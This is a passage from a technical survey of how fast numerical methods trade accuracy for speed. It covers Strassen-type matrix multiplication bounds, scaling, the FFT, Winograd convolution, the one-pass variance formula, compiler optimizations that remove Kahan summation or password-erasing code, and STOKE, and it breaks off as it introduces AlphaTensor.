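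The prefactor Q counts roundings. Each output entry has a count, which is the number of products it uses plus the largest number of entries of A and B that go into any one of those products. Q is the largest count over all output entries. In Strassen's scheme, c₁₁ uses four products, and one of them, p₁, involves two entries of A and two of B, so the count for c₁₁ is 4 + 4 = 8.

Now let K be the number of columns of A, which is also the number of terms in each entry of the product, and let K₀ be the same number for the small scheme. If a program uses L levels of recursion and then switches to the classical method, the theorem of Ballard and colleagues states that

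‖Ĉ − C‖ ≤ (K/K₀ᴸ + Q L) × (K/K₀ᴸ) × Eᴸ × u ‖A‖ ‖B‖,

apart from terms of order u². After L levels, the blocks left for the classical method have K/K₀ᴸ columns. The first bracket is the largest number of roundings that can affect any one contribution: up to K/K₀ᴸ in the classical multiplications and Q more for every level of block additions. The second bracket is the number of terms in each of those classical sums. Eᴸ is the growth of the numbers themselves. Since the count of roundings rises only in proportion to L, while Eᴸ rises exponentially, E usually dominates.

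For n = 1,024 and one level of Strassen's method, the formula gives 520 × 512 × 12, or about 3.2 million, times u. That is 3.5 × 10⁻¹⁰, which matches Brent's recursion. With L = 0, the formula reduces to the classical K² u ‖A‖ ‖B‖. Unlike Bini and Lotti's bound, it covers rectangular schemes, any number of levels and any coefficients. It can also be tighter because it accounts for the size of each coefficient. For one scheme that multiplies 4 × 4 by 4 × 2 matrices and uses coefficients of ±1/2, E is 89, while the earlier definitions give 125.

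Ballard and colleagues list the best values of E they knew for 17 fast schemes. Four of these schemes appear below beside the classical one, with the powers that apply after two, three and four levels.

| Scheme | Rank (classical count) | E | E² | E³ | E⁴ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classical, 2×2 by 2×2 | 8 (8) | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 |
| Strassen, 2×2 by 2×2 | 7 (8) | 12 | 144 | 1,728 | 20,736 |
| 3×3 by 3×3 | 23 (27) | 29 | 841 | 24,389 | 707,281 |
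| 4×2 by 2×3 | 20 (24) | 34 | 1,156 | 39,304 | 1.3 × 10⁶ |
| 3×6 by 6×3 | 40 (54) | 728.5 | 5.3 × 10⁵ | 3.9 × 10⁸ | 2.8 × 10¹¹ |

These powers overstate the differences between schemes of different shapes. A scheme with K₀ = 6 cuts the classical sums to a sixth of their length at each level, which shrinks both brackets in the theorem. For large matrices, the ratio of a scheme's bound to the classical one is therefore about (E/K₀²)ᴸ, which is a factor per level of 3 for Strassen's scheme and about 20 for the 3×6 by 6×3 scheme. This correction can reverse a ranking. Rearranged to multiply 3×3 by 3×6 matrices, the rank-40 scheme has a smaller E, 428, but its K₀ is only 3, so the factor per level rises to about 48.

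The next table sets the relative bound against the share of the classical multiplications that remains.

| Scheme | Levels | Multiplications, as a share of classical | Error bound, relative to classical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strassen | 1 | 87.5% | 3 |
| 3×3 by 3×3 | 1 | 85.2% | 3.2 |
| Strassen | 2 | 76.6% | 9 |
| 3×6 by 6×3 | 1 | 74.1% | 20 |
| Strassen | 4 | 58.6% | 81 |
| 3×6 by 6×3 | 2 | 54.9% | 410 |
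| 3×6 by 6×3 | 4 | 30.1% | 168,000 |

When Ballard and colleagues plotted all their schemes this way, most fell along a narrow band in which fewer multiplications go with a looser bound. This loss may be avoidable, because the pattern covers only schemes found by 2016 and no theorem rules out a better one. The known schemes already offered some choice, since one level of the 3 × 3 scheme does less work than one level of Strassen's for almost the same bound.

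### Equal speed, unequal accuracy

Within a single shape and rank, much of the variation in accuracy turned out to have nothing to do with speed. Ballard and colleagues used numerical search to collect 479 schemes that multiply 4 × 2 by 2 × 3 matrices with 20 multiplications. A search that minimizes rank treats all of them as equal. Yet they had 208 different combinations of nonzero count, Q and E. These four show the range:

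| Scheme | Nonzero coefficients | Q | E |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewest nonzeros | 130 | 14 | 34 |
| Lowest Q | 138 | 12 | 34 |
| Lowest E | 134 | 13 | 32 |
| A poor scheme of the same rank | 156 | 26 | 132 |

This is the clearest case of unselected variation. The poor scheme uses as many multiplications as the others, but each level of recursion makes its bound almost four times looser relative to that of the scheme with the fewest nonzeros. After three levels the gap is a factor of about 59, even before counting Q. The poor scheme also needs more additions, so the loss of accuracy brings no benefit. The good schemes still involve a trade-off, since none has the lowest value in more than one column, but it is tiny. Reducing E from 34 to 32 requires four more nonzero coefficients.

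To see whether the bounds predict actual errors, the researchers ran all four schemes on 100 pairs of random matrices, 4,096 × 256 and 256 × 2,187, with one to six levels of recursion. They tested entries between 0 and 1 and entries between −1 and 1 separately, measuring errors against the classical result in quadruple precision. Errors rose with each level but stayed well below the bounds. The poor scheme was noticeably less accurate in both cases. When all entries were positive, the scheme with E = 32 had larger errors than the one with E = 34, even though both its E and its Q were lower. With entries of both signs, the three good schemes were practically indistinguishable. E is therefore much more useful for rejecting bad schemes than for choosing between good ones.

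Counting nonzeros as well as multiplications would have ruled out the poor scheme. Schemes of the same shape and rank with fewer nonzeros also tend to have lower Q and E, so optimizing more thoroughly for speed often improves accuracy by accident. Counting additions is less reliable, because it favors Winograd's less accurate variant over Strassen's original formulas. The variant saves additions by computing some partial sums once and using them several times, but its tables have 42 nonzeros when written out in full, compared with 36 for Strassen's.

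For 2 × 3 by 3 × 2 matrices, an automated logic solver produced more than 10,000 schemes with 11 multiplications, the fewest possible. A plain combination of Strassen's scheme with the classical method had better accuracy values than all the others. Speed and accuracy therefore appear not to conflict for this size, at least among schemes whose coefficients are all 0, 1 or −1.

Further accuracy is available from mixing schemes. In Strassen's scheme the two diagonal blocks of C have a growth factor of 12 and the other two have 4. With two levels of the same formulas, the diagonal blocks of the diagonal blocks get 12 × 12 = 144. D'Alberto found that a program can do better by using a variant at the second level for some of the seven products. One suitable variant swaps the columns of B and then swaps the columns of the result back, which moves the factor of 12 to the off-diagonal blocks. If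 the program uses it for p₁, p₃ and p₄, half of the total of 12 for each diagonal block comes from products that use the variant and half from products that don't. Every part of those blocks then gets

6 × 12 + 6 × 4 = 96.

The bound falls by a third, and the number of multiplications doesn't change. Ballard and colleagues used the same idea to reduce the two-level factor of a 3 × 2 by 2 × 3 scheme from 400 to 352, with three variants.

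### Rescaling the matrices

Better coefficients lower E but leave ‖A‖ ‖B‖ in the bound, and that factor causes the worst losses when a matrix mixes large and small entries. A program can reduce it by rescaling the matrices before it multiplies them. Take z = 10⁻⁹ and

```
A = | 1  1 |     B = | z  1 |     AB = | 2z  2 |
    | 1  1 |         | z  1 |          | 2z  2 |
```

Strassen's method computes the top left entry as 2(1 + z) + 0 − 2 + 0. In double precision, 1 + z loses about half of the digits of z, so the result is 2.00000017 × 10⁻⁹ instead of 2 × 10⁻⁹. With z = 10⁻¹⁷, the result would be 0. But the first column of B affects only the first column of the product, so a program can divide that column by z, multiply the resulting two matrices of ones without error, and multiply the first column of the result by z.

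Ballard and colleagues call this method outside scaling and credit it to Dumitrescu. It divides each row of A and each column of B by its largest entry, then undoes the scaling in the product. The error in cᵢⱼ then depends on the largest entries in row i of A and column j of B, and no longer on the rest of the two matrices. Scaling by powers of two adds no rounding error.

Outside scaling does nothing for the following pair, because every row of A and every column of B already has 1 as its largest entry:

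```
A = | 1  z |     B = | z  z |     AB = | 2z  2z |
    | 1  z |         | 1  1 |          | 2z  2z |
```

Here Strassen's method computes the top right entry as (z − 1) + (1 + z), and again loses digits of z. The remedy is inside scaling, which multiplies column k of A by a factor dₖ and divides row k of B by the same factor. The factors cancel in the product, so there is nothing to reverse afterwards. Ballard and colleagues choose

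dₖ = √(largest entry of row k of B / largest entry of column k of A),

in absolute values, which makes the column and the row equally large. If z = 10⁻⁸, all eight entries become 10⁻⁴, and the top right entry comes out as 0 + 2 × 10⁻⁸.

A program can also alternate between the two kinds of scaling. Each step either tightens the error bound or leaves it the same, and the improvements shrink quickly. In the example with e = 10⁻⁹, Strassen's method lost an entry of 10⁻¹⁸ completely. One round of outside then inside scaling recovers six or seven digits of that entry, and two rounds recover about eleven.

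Scaling makes bad cases rarer but does not restore the componentwise bound, because it leaves some matrices unchanged. If A and B both have the rows (1, z) and (z, 1), the largest entry in every row and column is already 1, so neither kind of scaling has any effect. The off-diagonal entries of the product are 2z, and Strassen's method computes them with a relative error of about u/z.

Ballard and colleagues tested the methods on three kinds of random matrices with 2,000 rows and columns. Scaling made no real difference when all entries were drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, because there was little to repair. They built the other two kinds to resemble the difficult examples, with some blocks larger or smaller than the rest by a factor of up to 4 million. Outside scaling alone gave relative errors several orders of magnitude larger than the best method on one of these, and inside scaling alone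 did badly on the other. Two rounds of outside and inside scaling did well on both. A correctness check using only uniform random matrices would not have revealed the unscaled method's weakness.

Scaling adds a number of operations proportional to the size of the matrices, which is small compared with the multiplication itself but still takes noticeable time. On one core of a 2.4 GHz Intel processor, one level of Strassen's method was faster than the classical method from about n = 2,500. With two scaling steps, it was faster only from about n = 3,500. Between those sizes, scaling to protect the small entries cancelled the gain in speed. The researchers had not fully optimized the scaling code, so a better implementation would narrow that range.

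### Lowering the growth factor at a fixed rank

The 479 schemes came from a search that did not look for accuracy, and the researchers sorted them afterwards. A search can instead aim for accuracy among schemes of equal rank. One source of such schemes is the identity AB = (AQ⁻¹)(QB), which holds for any invertible matrix Q. Applying Strassen's formulas to AQ⁻¹ and QB and writing the result in terms of A and B gives a new exact scheme with seven multiplications. Let Q be the diagonal matrix with entries 1 and t, for some positive number t. The second column of A is then divided by t, the second row of B is multiplied by t, and the growth factor becomes

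E = 8 + 2t + 2/t.

At t = 1 this is 12, the same as Strassen's. At t = 8 it is 24.25, and at t = 1,024 it is over 2,000. All these schemes are correct and have the same rank, and when t is a power of two the coefficients cause no rounding. Only a search that includes E in its score would rank t = 1 above the others.

Vermeylen and Van Barel (2023), in *Stability Improvements for Fast Matrix Multiplication*, apply this kind of selection to larger schemes. For 2 × 2 matrices, changes of basis like the one above produce every scheme of rank 7 from Strassen's. Schemes for larger matrices can also vary in other ways, which mathematicians don't fully understand. Other researchers had already introduced up to 17 free parameters into schemes that multiply 3 × 3 matrices with 23 multiplications. Vermeylen and Van Barel found what they believe are the first families of schemes with free parameters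 for other sizes, including the product of two 4 × 4 matrices and that of a 3 × 4 matrix and a 4 × 5 matrix.

The first stage of their method searches for exact schemes by minimizing the squared error in the equations a scheme must satisfy, as Brent's search did in 1970. Constraints push most coefficients toward 0, 1 or −1 and leave a few free. Another constraint limits the size of the coefficients, because the search can otherwise move toward approximate schemes that use fewer multiplications but become exact only as their coefficients grow without limit. The large terms in those schemes must cancel, which ruins the accuracy. In the second stage, a standard optimization routine adjusts the free parameters to minimize E and then rounds them to powers of two. This stage takes little computation because a family of schemes has far fewer parameters than a scheme has coefficients.

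For several matrix sizes the method lowered both Q and E, and for some it also reduced the number of nonzeros, which makes the algorithm faster as well as more accurate. The rank stayed the same. The earlier schemes were therefore less accurate than they could have been at the same speed, and adding E to the objective was enough to improve them. But the 2023 work measures success by the bound, and experiments in 2016 had shown that a slightly smaller E doesn't guarantee smaller errors.

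### Why the classical method stayed the default

Ballard and colleagues argue that the loss of accuracy "is not prohibitive" in typical use, and object that people avoid fast methods even where they would save time. Their argument depends largely on using few levels of recursion. Practical programs stop after one or two anyway, because the extra additions and memory traffic soon outweigh the saved multiplications. One level of Strassen's method weakens the accuracy guarantee by about 1.6 bits, and two levels by about 3.2 bits. Few users would notice that loss out of the 53 significant bits of double precision. Measured errors are smaller than the bounds, and scaling reduces the error for many of the matrices on which the method does badly.

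The argument is convincing for someone who knows the matrices and needs accuracy relative to their largest entries. Someone writing a general library doesn't know what the matrices will contain or how callers will use the product. Some callers need the small entries to be correct, and others mix physical units. Changing the unit of one quantity can multiply a column of A and divide the matching row of B by the same number. This leaves the exact product and the classical componentwise bound unchanged, but it can loosen the normwise bound by any factor. With Strassen's method, the accuracy of a result can therefore depend on whether someone entered lengths in meters or millimeters.

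The BLAS specification doesn't settle whether Strassen's method is allowed, because the method is "numerically stable" under one definition but not the other. People wrote the specification for human readers, decades before AI systems began to rewrite numerical code. A vendor could replace the classical method with Strassen's and still comply, and a program that relied on accurate small entries would get worse results without any change to its own code.

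Cray and IBM both included Strassen routines in their libraries, and Bailey, Lee and Simon, in *Using Strassen's Algorithm to Accelerate the Solution of Linear Systems*, ran the method for matrices of arbitrary shape on the CRAY-2 and CRAY Y-MP supercomputers. Accuracy was one obstacle to wider use. The method also needs extra memory for intermediate blocks, which Bailey and colleagues worked to reduce, as well as special handling for matrices with odd dimensions and a switching point tuned to each machine. One level of recursion saves at most an eighth of the multiplications. In the 2016 tests, the method became faster than the conventional one at a matrix size of about 2,500, far above the 100 or so that Higham had reported in 1990, though on different machines.

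The balance also depends on the number format. One level can lose 1.6 bits, which is 3% of the significant bits in double precision but 20% of the eight in bfloat16.

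## Other fast methods and optimizing compilers before 2022

Strassen's method does less arithmetic than the classical method but has a looser error bound. Matrix multiplication might be unusual in this respect, since the fast Fourier transform needs far fewer operations than the method it replaced and is also more accurate.

### The fast Fourier transform

The discrete Fourier transform finds how strongly each of N frequencies is present in a signal of N samples, x₀ to x_(N−1). Each output is a weighted sum of all the samples,

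X_k = x₀ + x₁wᵏ + x₂w²ᵏ + … + x_(N−1)w^((N−1)k),

where w is the complex number e^(−2πi/N), so every weight has absolute value 1. Computing the N sums directly takes about N² multiplications. The fast Fourier transform (FFT), which Cooley and Tukey published in 1965, takes about (N/2) log₂ N. For a signal of 1,048,576 samples, that is about 10 million multiplications instead of 1.1 trillion.

The FFT saves work by sharing partial sums between outputs. For N = 4, the formulas are:

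```
X0 = (x0 + x2) +   (x1 + x3)
X2 = (x0 + x2) -   (x1 + x3)
X1 = (x0 - x2) - i (x1 - x3)
X3 = (x0 - x2) + i (x1 - x3)
```

Each bracket appears in two outputs but needs computing only once, so the four outputs take 8 additions and subtractions instead of 12. For longer signals, the method reuses results this way at every scale.

The output X₀ shows why the FFT is also more accurate. X₀ is the sum of all the samples, and both methods need N − 1 additions to compute it. The direct method adds the samples one after another, so the first sample passes through all N − 1 additions, each of which can introduce a rounding error. The FFT adds the samples in pairs, then adds those sums in pairs, and so on, so each sample passes through only log₂ N additions. With 1,048,576 samples, each one passes through 20 additions instead of up to 1,048,575.

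In bfloat16, adding 1,024 ones in sequence gives 256, because 256 + 1 rounds back to 256 and the total stops growing. Adding them in pairs gives 1 + 1 = 2, then 2 + 2 = 4, and reaches exactly 1,024 after ten rounds, using the same number of additions (1,023).

The errors grow with N as follows, up to constant factors:

| | Direct summation | FFT |
|---|---|---|
| Worst case | N | log N |
| Average, random inputs | √N | √(log N) |

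FFTW's *FFT Accuracy Benchmark Comments*, the notes to a comparison of many FFT programs, credits the worst-case rate for the FFT to a 1966 paper by Gentleman and Sande and the average rate to Schatzman in 1996.

In the formulas for N = 4, every output contains every sample exactly once. Unlike Strassen's formulas, the FFT has no unwanted terms to cancel, so each output's error depends only on the sizes of the terms in its own sum. *Numerical Stability of Fast Trigonometric Transforms* describes a proof of the logarithmic rate. The proof uses a factorization of the transform into simple matrices that goes back to Gauss. These matrices are unitary, meaning that multiplying by them leaves a vector's length unchanged, so no stage can amplify the errors from earlier stages.

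Both rates depend on accurate values for the powers of w, which programmers call twiddle factors. A program can calculate them in advance with a good sine and cosine routine and store them in a table. To save memory and time, many programs instead start from a few values and obtain the rest by a recurrence, for example by repeatedly multiplying by w. According to FFTW, most such recurrences accumulate errors in proportion to √N, N or even N², which far exceeds the FFT's own error, though a test on a short signal would barely show it.

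A program can save memory without losing this much accuracy. A recurrence that Buneman published in 1987 needs a table of only about log N values and matches the average error rate of the FFT. In the GNU Scientific Library, the routine with the inaccurate recurrence was also slower than another routine that used accurate tables. Another program in the comparison calculated its angles by repeated addition, although one multiplication per angle would have been more accurate.

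### Winograd convolution

Convolution is the main operation in many neural networks that process images. It slides a small grid of weights, often 3 × 3, across an image and computes a weighted sum at each position. Around 1980 Shmuel Winograd, whose variant of Strassen's method has the larger growth factor, proved how few multiplications this can take. In one dimension, with input values d₀ to d₃ and weights g₀ to g₂, two neighboring outputs are

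y₀ = d₀g₀ + d₁g₁ + d₂g₂ and y₁ = d₁g₀ + d₂g₁ + d₃g₂.

The direct method uses six multiplications. The fast method uses four:

```
m1 = (d0 - d2) g0
m2 = (d1 + d2) (g0 + g1 + g2)/2
m3 = (d2 - d1) (g0 - g1 + g2)/2
m4 = (d1 - d3) g2

y0 = m1 + m2 + m3
y1 = m2 - m3 - m4
```

The halved sums of weights don't add to the four multiplications, because a program computes them once and reuses them across the whole image. But the method has the same weakness as Strassen's formulas, because m₁ contains d₂g₀, which is not part of y₀ and has to cancel against the same term in m₂ + m₃.

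The method treats the inputs and weights as coefficients of polynomials, evaluates the polynomials at several points, multiplies the values and converts the result back. The number of outputs computed together is the tile size. A tile of m outputs with three weights needs m + 2 points, and the formulas contain powers of those points. Larger tiles need fewer multiplications per output but more cancellation. With tiles of eight, for example, one good set of points includes 4, and the conversion back multiplies by 4⁷ = 16,384, so large intermediate numbers have to cancel to leave results of ordinary size.

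Barabasz, Anderson and colleagues (2018), in *Error Analysis and Improving the Accuracy of Winograd Convolution*, proved an error bound for this family of algorithms and showed that it grows at least exponentially with tile size. They then measured the error in single precision on random inputs and weights between −1 and 1, using direct convolution in double precision as the reference. For 3 × 3 weights, these are some of their results, with the best points they found for each size:

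| Output tile | Multiplications per output | Average error | Error relative to direct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 × 1 (direct) | 9 | 4.63 × 10⁻⁸ | 1 |
| 2 × 2 | 4 | 7.65 × 10⁻⁸ | 1.7 |
| 4 × 4 | 2.25 | 3.29 × 10⁻⁷ | 7 |
| 6 × 6 | 1.78 | 8.79 × 10⁻⁷ | 19 |
| 8 × 8 | 1.56 | 7.35 × 10⁻⁶ | 159 |
| 12 × 12 | 1.36 | 1.99 × 10⁻⁴ | 4,300 |
| 16 × 16 | 1.27 | 1.93 × 10⁻² | 417,000 |

The first step removes more than half of the multiplications and less than doubles the error. Going from 6 × 6 to 16 × 16 removes another 29% but multiplies the error by about 22,000. An optimizer that counted only multiplications would keep enlarging the tile. In half precision, where the unit roundoff is 8,192 times larger than in single precision, the same growth would produce errors of several percent even with the 8 × 8 tile.

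For a fixed tile size, however, much of the error depends on the choice of points. Any set of distinct points gives a mathematically correct algorithm with the same number of these multiplications, so selecting for a low count does not favor accurate points. Barabasz and colleagues tried more than 40,000 sets and found it very easy to pick points that cause huge errors. They know of no systematic way to choose the best set. The Chebyshev nodes, which textbooks recommend for similar problems, did far better than typical random choices but not as well as small integers and simple fractions. The researchers were surprised that one of the best sets included −3. They attribute this to −3 needing only two significant bits and differing from −1 and 1 by powers of two.

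Two other changes reduced the error without adding multiplications. Adding the terms of each transform in order, starting with those that have small coefficients, improved accuracy by about 12% in two dimensions. Replacing one of the points with a formal "point at infinity" reduced the error by between 20% and 70% in sets that were already good. Computing the transforms in double precision typically removed about a third of the error but was slower.

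Software developers had already reduced the errors in Winograd convolution by limiting the tile size. By 2018, according to Barabasz and colleagues, no deep learning framework used output tiles larger than 3 × 3 with 5 × 5 weights, because the errors were too large. Winograd convolution could still be about twice as fast as the direct method in neural networks.

### Variance in one pass

A much simpler formula can fail even more badly. The variance of n numbers measures how far they spread around their mean. The obvious program reads the data twice, first to find the mean and then to add up the squared differences from it. A program that wants to read the data only once can use the algebraically equivalent formula

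variance = (sum of the squares − (sum)²/n) / (n − 1).

For large datasets, reading the data once instead of twice can save a lot of time. But suppose the data are 1,000,000,007, 1,000,000,008 and 1,000,000,009, whose variance is exactly 1. In double precision, the one-pass formula gives the following:

| Step | Exact value | Computed value |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of the squares | 3,000,000,048,000,000,194 | 3,000,000,048,000,000,000 |
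| (Sum)²/3 | 3,000,000,048,000,000,192 | 3,000,000,048,000,000,512 |
| Difference | 2 | −512 |
| Variance | 1 | −256 |

Around 3 × 10¹⁸, neighboring double-precision numbers are 512 apart, so the format cannot represent a difference of 2. Each computed value in the first two rows is correct to about sixteen digits, but the subtraction cancels all of them. A variance can't be negative, and a program that then takes the square root to get the standard deviation will get an error or NaN ("not a number").

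The two-pass program finds the mean, 1,000,000,008, and the differences −1, 0 and 1. It returns exactly 1.

One pass can also work if the program first subtracts the first data value from every number. The data become 0, 1 and 2, with sum 3 and sum of squares 5, and the formula gives (5 − 9/3)/2 = 1. This takes one more subtraction per number, so an optimizer that counts operations would remove it. The shortened program would still pass its tests if the test data were centered near zero, where the two versions agree to many digits. They differ on timestamps, map coordinates and sensor readings with a large constant offset.

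### How a compiler deletes Kahan's correction

In the examples so far, a person chose the formula. Compilers, which translate source code into machine instructions, also rewrite programs to make them faster, and did so for decades before language models could. Darulova, Horn and Sharma (2017) note in *Sound Mixed-Precision Optimization with Rewriting* that running fewer operations makes a program faster, but that the effect on rounding error is "less clear-cut". A compiler that treats floating-point numbers as real numbers can remove operations whose only purpose is to control rounding error.

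William Kahan's summation method, from 1965, contains several such operations. It keeps a second variable, c, that records what rounding removed from the running total:

```c
double sum = 0.0, c = 0.0;
for (int i = 0; i < n; i++) {
    double y = x[i] - c;     // apply the last correction
    double t = sum + y;      // low digits of y may be lost here
    c = (t - sum) - y;       // work out what was lost
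    sum = t;
}
```

Suppose sum is 10¹⁶, c is 0 and the next two numbers are both 1. For the first 1, t = 10¹⁶ + 1 rounds to 10¹⁶, so t − sum is 0 and c becomes −1. For the second, y = 1 − (−1) = 2, and sum becomes 10¹⁶ + 2, which is correct. A plain loop would lose both ones. The error bound of Kahan's method barely depends on how many numbers the program adds, but each number takes four additions or subtractions instead of one.

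A compiler that may use the algebra of real numbers can simplify the loop as follows:

1. Replace t by its definition, so that c = ((sum + y) − sum) − y.
2. Regroup the terms, so that c = (sum − sum) + (y − y).
3. Conclude that c is always 0, and delete the line that computes it.
4. Replace x[i] − 0 by x[i], so that y is just the next number.

What remains is

```c
for (int i = 0; i < n; i++)
    sum = sum + x[i];
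```

This is the plain loop the programmer was trying to avoid. The compiler has removed three of the four operations per number, and the loop runs faster. If the data are 10¹⁶ followed by a thousand ones, the original program returns 10¹⁶ + 1,000 and the simplified loop returns 10¹⁶. On a test with numbers of similar size, the two results would agree within most tolerances.

Whether a compiler may do this depends on the language. The original C language of the 1970s allowed compilers to regroup sums and products, even across parentheses. The 1989 ANSI standard withdrew that permission, partly for the sake of numerical programs, so a compiler that follows the standard has to preserve Kahan's correction. Compiler makers then offered regrouping as an option. GCC, a widely used compiler, includes it in the setting `-ffast-math`, and its documentation warns that regrouping violates the C standard.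 Intel's older C++ compiler allowed it by default.

The standard therefore closed the gap for people who follow it, but the option reopens it for a whole program. The person who turns on the option to speed up a large project may never have seen the summation routine, which someone else may have written years earlier. A developer who knows about the problem can compile the routine's file without the option, with almost no effect on the rest of the program.

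Regrouping can also make a program more accurate, although compilers do it for speed. A compiler that is allowed to regroup often splits a plain summation loop into four or eight partial sums, because processors can add several pairs of numbers at once. Each number then passes through fewer additions, as in the FFT. With four partial sums, the example with a thousand ones comes to about 10¹⁶ + 750, better than the plain loop's 10¹⁶ but worse than Kahan's result.

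Even without regrouping, a compiler can change a program's accuracy by choosing where to store numbers. Older x86 processors could hold intermediate results in 80-bit registers, which are more precise than a 64-bit double. In FFTW's comparison, some FFT programs with poor recurrences gave accurate results on these machines because the compiler happened to keep the right variables in registers. The same source code was less accurate on other processors. The source code alone did not determine which precision the recurrence would use. Declaring the variables with the longer type would have removed the uncertainty, but none of the programs in the comparison did so.

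### Erasing a password

Security-related code can disappear in the same way. A program that handles a password should erase it from memory afterwards, because an attacker who later finds a way to read the program's memory could otherwise recover it. D'Silva, Payer and Song (2015), in *The Correctness-Security Gap in Compiler Optimization*, discuss a function much like this one:

```c
char *hash_password(void) {
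    char password[64];
    char *hash = malloc(41);
    fgets(password, 64, stdin);
    compute_hash(password, hash);
    memset(password, 0, 64);     // erase the password
    return hash;
}
```

The call to `memset` overwrites the password with zeros. An optimizing compiler looks for dead stores, which are writes to memory that no later instruction reads. Nothing reads `password` between the `memset` and the return, and because the array is local to the function, no valid program can read it afterward. Removing the `memset` leaves the function's result unchanged on every input, so the compiler deletes the call. The password then stays in memory until another part of the program overwrites it.

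GCC removes dead stores whenever optimization is on. The compiler has no bug here, and researchers have formally proved the optimization correct. The proofs show that the program computes the same function before and after, but they cover only the values of the program's variables and omit what remains in the machine's memory. D'Silva and colleagues identify this omission as the cause of the problem. No test of the function's output could reveal the difference in memory.

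The C standard defines what a program must compute and which actions an outside observer can rely on, such as writing to a file. It does not generally specify how much memory, time or power a program uses. A GCC developer, responding to a bug report about deleted security code, stressed that the compiler only tried to preserve what the standard specifies. Programmers had assumed that a statement in the source code would remain in the compiled program. *Silent Bugs Matter* (Xu, Lu and colleagues, 2023) describes the same disagreement, in which compiler developers expect users to know every assumption in the specification and users believe that their code is secure.

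D'Silva and colleagues found related problems in other standard optimizations. Suppose a program stores a secret only if it is running with the right privileges:

```c
int secret = 0;
if (privileged)
    secret = KEY;
```

If the condition is usually true, a compiler can produce faster code by storing the key first and clearing it if the condition is false. The final value is the same, but an unprivileged run briefly holds the key in memory. Inlining, which copies a function's body into the function that calls it, can also keep a secret in memory longer, because the secret's storage then lasts as long as the caller runs.

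The loss in the password example is forced, since a program can't overwrite 64 bytes without writing them. But keeping the protection slows the program very little. Microsoft's libraries include a function, `SecureZeroMemory`, whose writes the compiler must not remove, and the 2023 edition of the C standard added a similar function, `memset_explicit`. Programmers can also mark a variable as `volatile`, which makes every access count as visible behavior. D'Silva and colleagues consider this a poor general solution because programmers often misuse `volatile`, compilers have implemented it incorrectly, and it does not help with many of the other optimizations. Turning off all optimization would work, but they cite an estimate that this slows programs fivefold.

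A compiler could instead check each removal for leaks, but this is much harder than checking that the output stays the same. Deng and Namjoshi (2016) proved that a program can check in a reasonable time whether removing dead stores preserves correctness. Deciding whether the removal introduces a new leak is PSPACE-hard even for programs with finitely many states, so an efficient method is unlikely to exist. For programs in general, no algorithm can decide it. Deng and Namjoshi proposed a cautious version of the optimization, which removes a store only when a simpler test shows that doing so is safe. It misses some harmless removals but never adds a leak. They also proved that several other compiler transformations are secure whenever they are correct.

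### A search with an explicit error limit

Compilers usually leave floating-point code as the programmer wrote it or, under an option such as `-ffast-math`, ignore rounding error. *Stochastic optimization of floating-point programs with tunable precision* (Schkufza, Sharma and Aiken, 2014) describes a program called STOKE, which searches for faster code that keeps numerical error within a limit set by the user.

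STOKE starts from a short piece of machine code and makes random changes, such as replacing an instruction or swapping two. It runs each candidate on test inputs and gives it a score that combines the expected run time with a penalty for wrong results. It usually keeps changes that lower the score, and sometimes keeps one that raises it so that the search doesn't get stuck. AlphaEvolve uses a similar loop of generating and scoring programs, with a language model in place of the random changes. For floating-point code, STOKE penalizes only error beyond a limit the user sets. Accuracy is therefore part of the correctness check, and a user can rerun the search with different limits to see how much speed they gain for each digit of accuracy they give up.

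With reduced precision, STOKE's versions of routines from Intel's handwritten numerical library ran up to six times faster than the originals. STOKE also made two complete programs, a physical simulation and a ray tracer (which draws images by following rays of light), more than 30% faster by rewriting parts that could tolerate less precision. Specialists had written Intel's routines, so much of the gain came from giving up digits that these uses didn't need, a loss the user had agreed to in advance.

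If the program checks an error limit only on some inputs, it can miss others that exceed the limit. Formal verification was impractical for most of these rewrites, so the researchers added a second random search that looks for inputs with the largest possible error. This search provides strong evidence, but not proof, that the error stays within the limit.

Tests that miss a single input can let an incorrect program through. *Evaluating Stochastic Floating-Point Superoptimization with STOKE*, a student project by Schaap, used STOKE to optimize the signum function, which returns the sign of a number, or 0 if the number is 0. STOKE's version returned 1 for an input of 0 and wasn't measurably faster than the original. Only two of the 2⁶⁴ bit patterns that a double can hold represent zero, so a test generator that picks patterns at random will practically never try it.

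The method of Darulova and colleagues avoids this dependence on test inputs. It changes both the precision of the variables and the order of the operations, and it accepts a change only if a mathematical analysis shows that the error stays within the user's limit for every input in a given range. The user must supply that range, and the guarantee does not cover inputs outside it.

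## AI search for fewer multiplications: AlphaTensor and AlphaEvolve, 2022 to 2025

STOKE and the method of Darulova and colleagues both let the user set a limit on numerical error. The AI systems that began searching for fast matrix multiplication schemes in 2022 had no such limit. Like Brent's program of 1970, they looked for schemes that are algebraically exact and use few multiplications. *Discovering faster matrix multiplication algorithms with reinforcement learning* (Fawzi, Balog and colleagues, 2022) describes AlphaTensor, a system from the AI company DeepMind that learned to find such schemes by playing a single-player game.

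### The game

AlphaTensor builds a scheme one multiplication at a time, filling in one column of each of the coefficient tables U, V and W. Its game board is a tensor, here a three-dimensional block of numbers. For 2 × 2 matrices the block has 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 cells, one for every combination of an entry of A, an entry of B and an entry of C. A cell holds 1 if the product of its A and B entries is a term in the sum for its C entry, and 0 otherwise. Since c₁₁ = a₁₁b₁₁ + a₁₂b₂₁, the cells (a₁₁, b₁₁, c₁₁) and (a₁₂, b₂₁, c₁₁) both hold 1. Eight cells hold 1, one for each multiplication in the classical method.

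On each move, the player picks three lists of coefficients, u, v and w, which become the next columns of U, V and W. The game then subtracts uᵢvⱼwₖ from every cell (i, j, k) and gives a reward of −1. It ends when every cell is 0, so the best strategy is to finish in as few moves as possible.

The classical method clears one cell per move and scores −8. Strassen's product p₁ = (a₁₁ + a₂₂)(b₁₁ + b₂₂), which goes into c₁₁ and c₂₂, subtracts 1 from eight cells at once. Two of them go from 1 to 0 and the other six from 0 to −1, so the block now has 12 nonzero cells instead of 8 and looks further from finished. Six more moves clear it, for a score of −7.

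For 4 × 4 matrices, the block has 4,096 cells, and the player has more than 10¹² possible moves at each turn, compared with hundreds in chess or Go. A neural network suggests promising moves and estimates how many more are needed to finish, and a tree search uses these estimates to look ahead. The network trains on its own games and on five million artificial puzzles. To make a puzzle, the researchers pick random columns and add up the blocks those columns produce, so they know a solution in advance. Without these puzzles, AlphaTensor never got below the classical count of 64 multiplications for 4 × 4 matrices.

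### An exact result with unknown rounding

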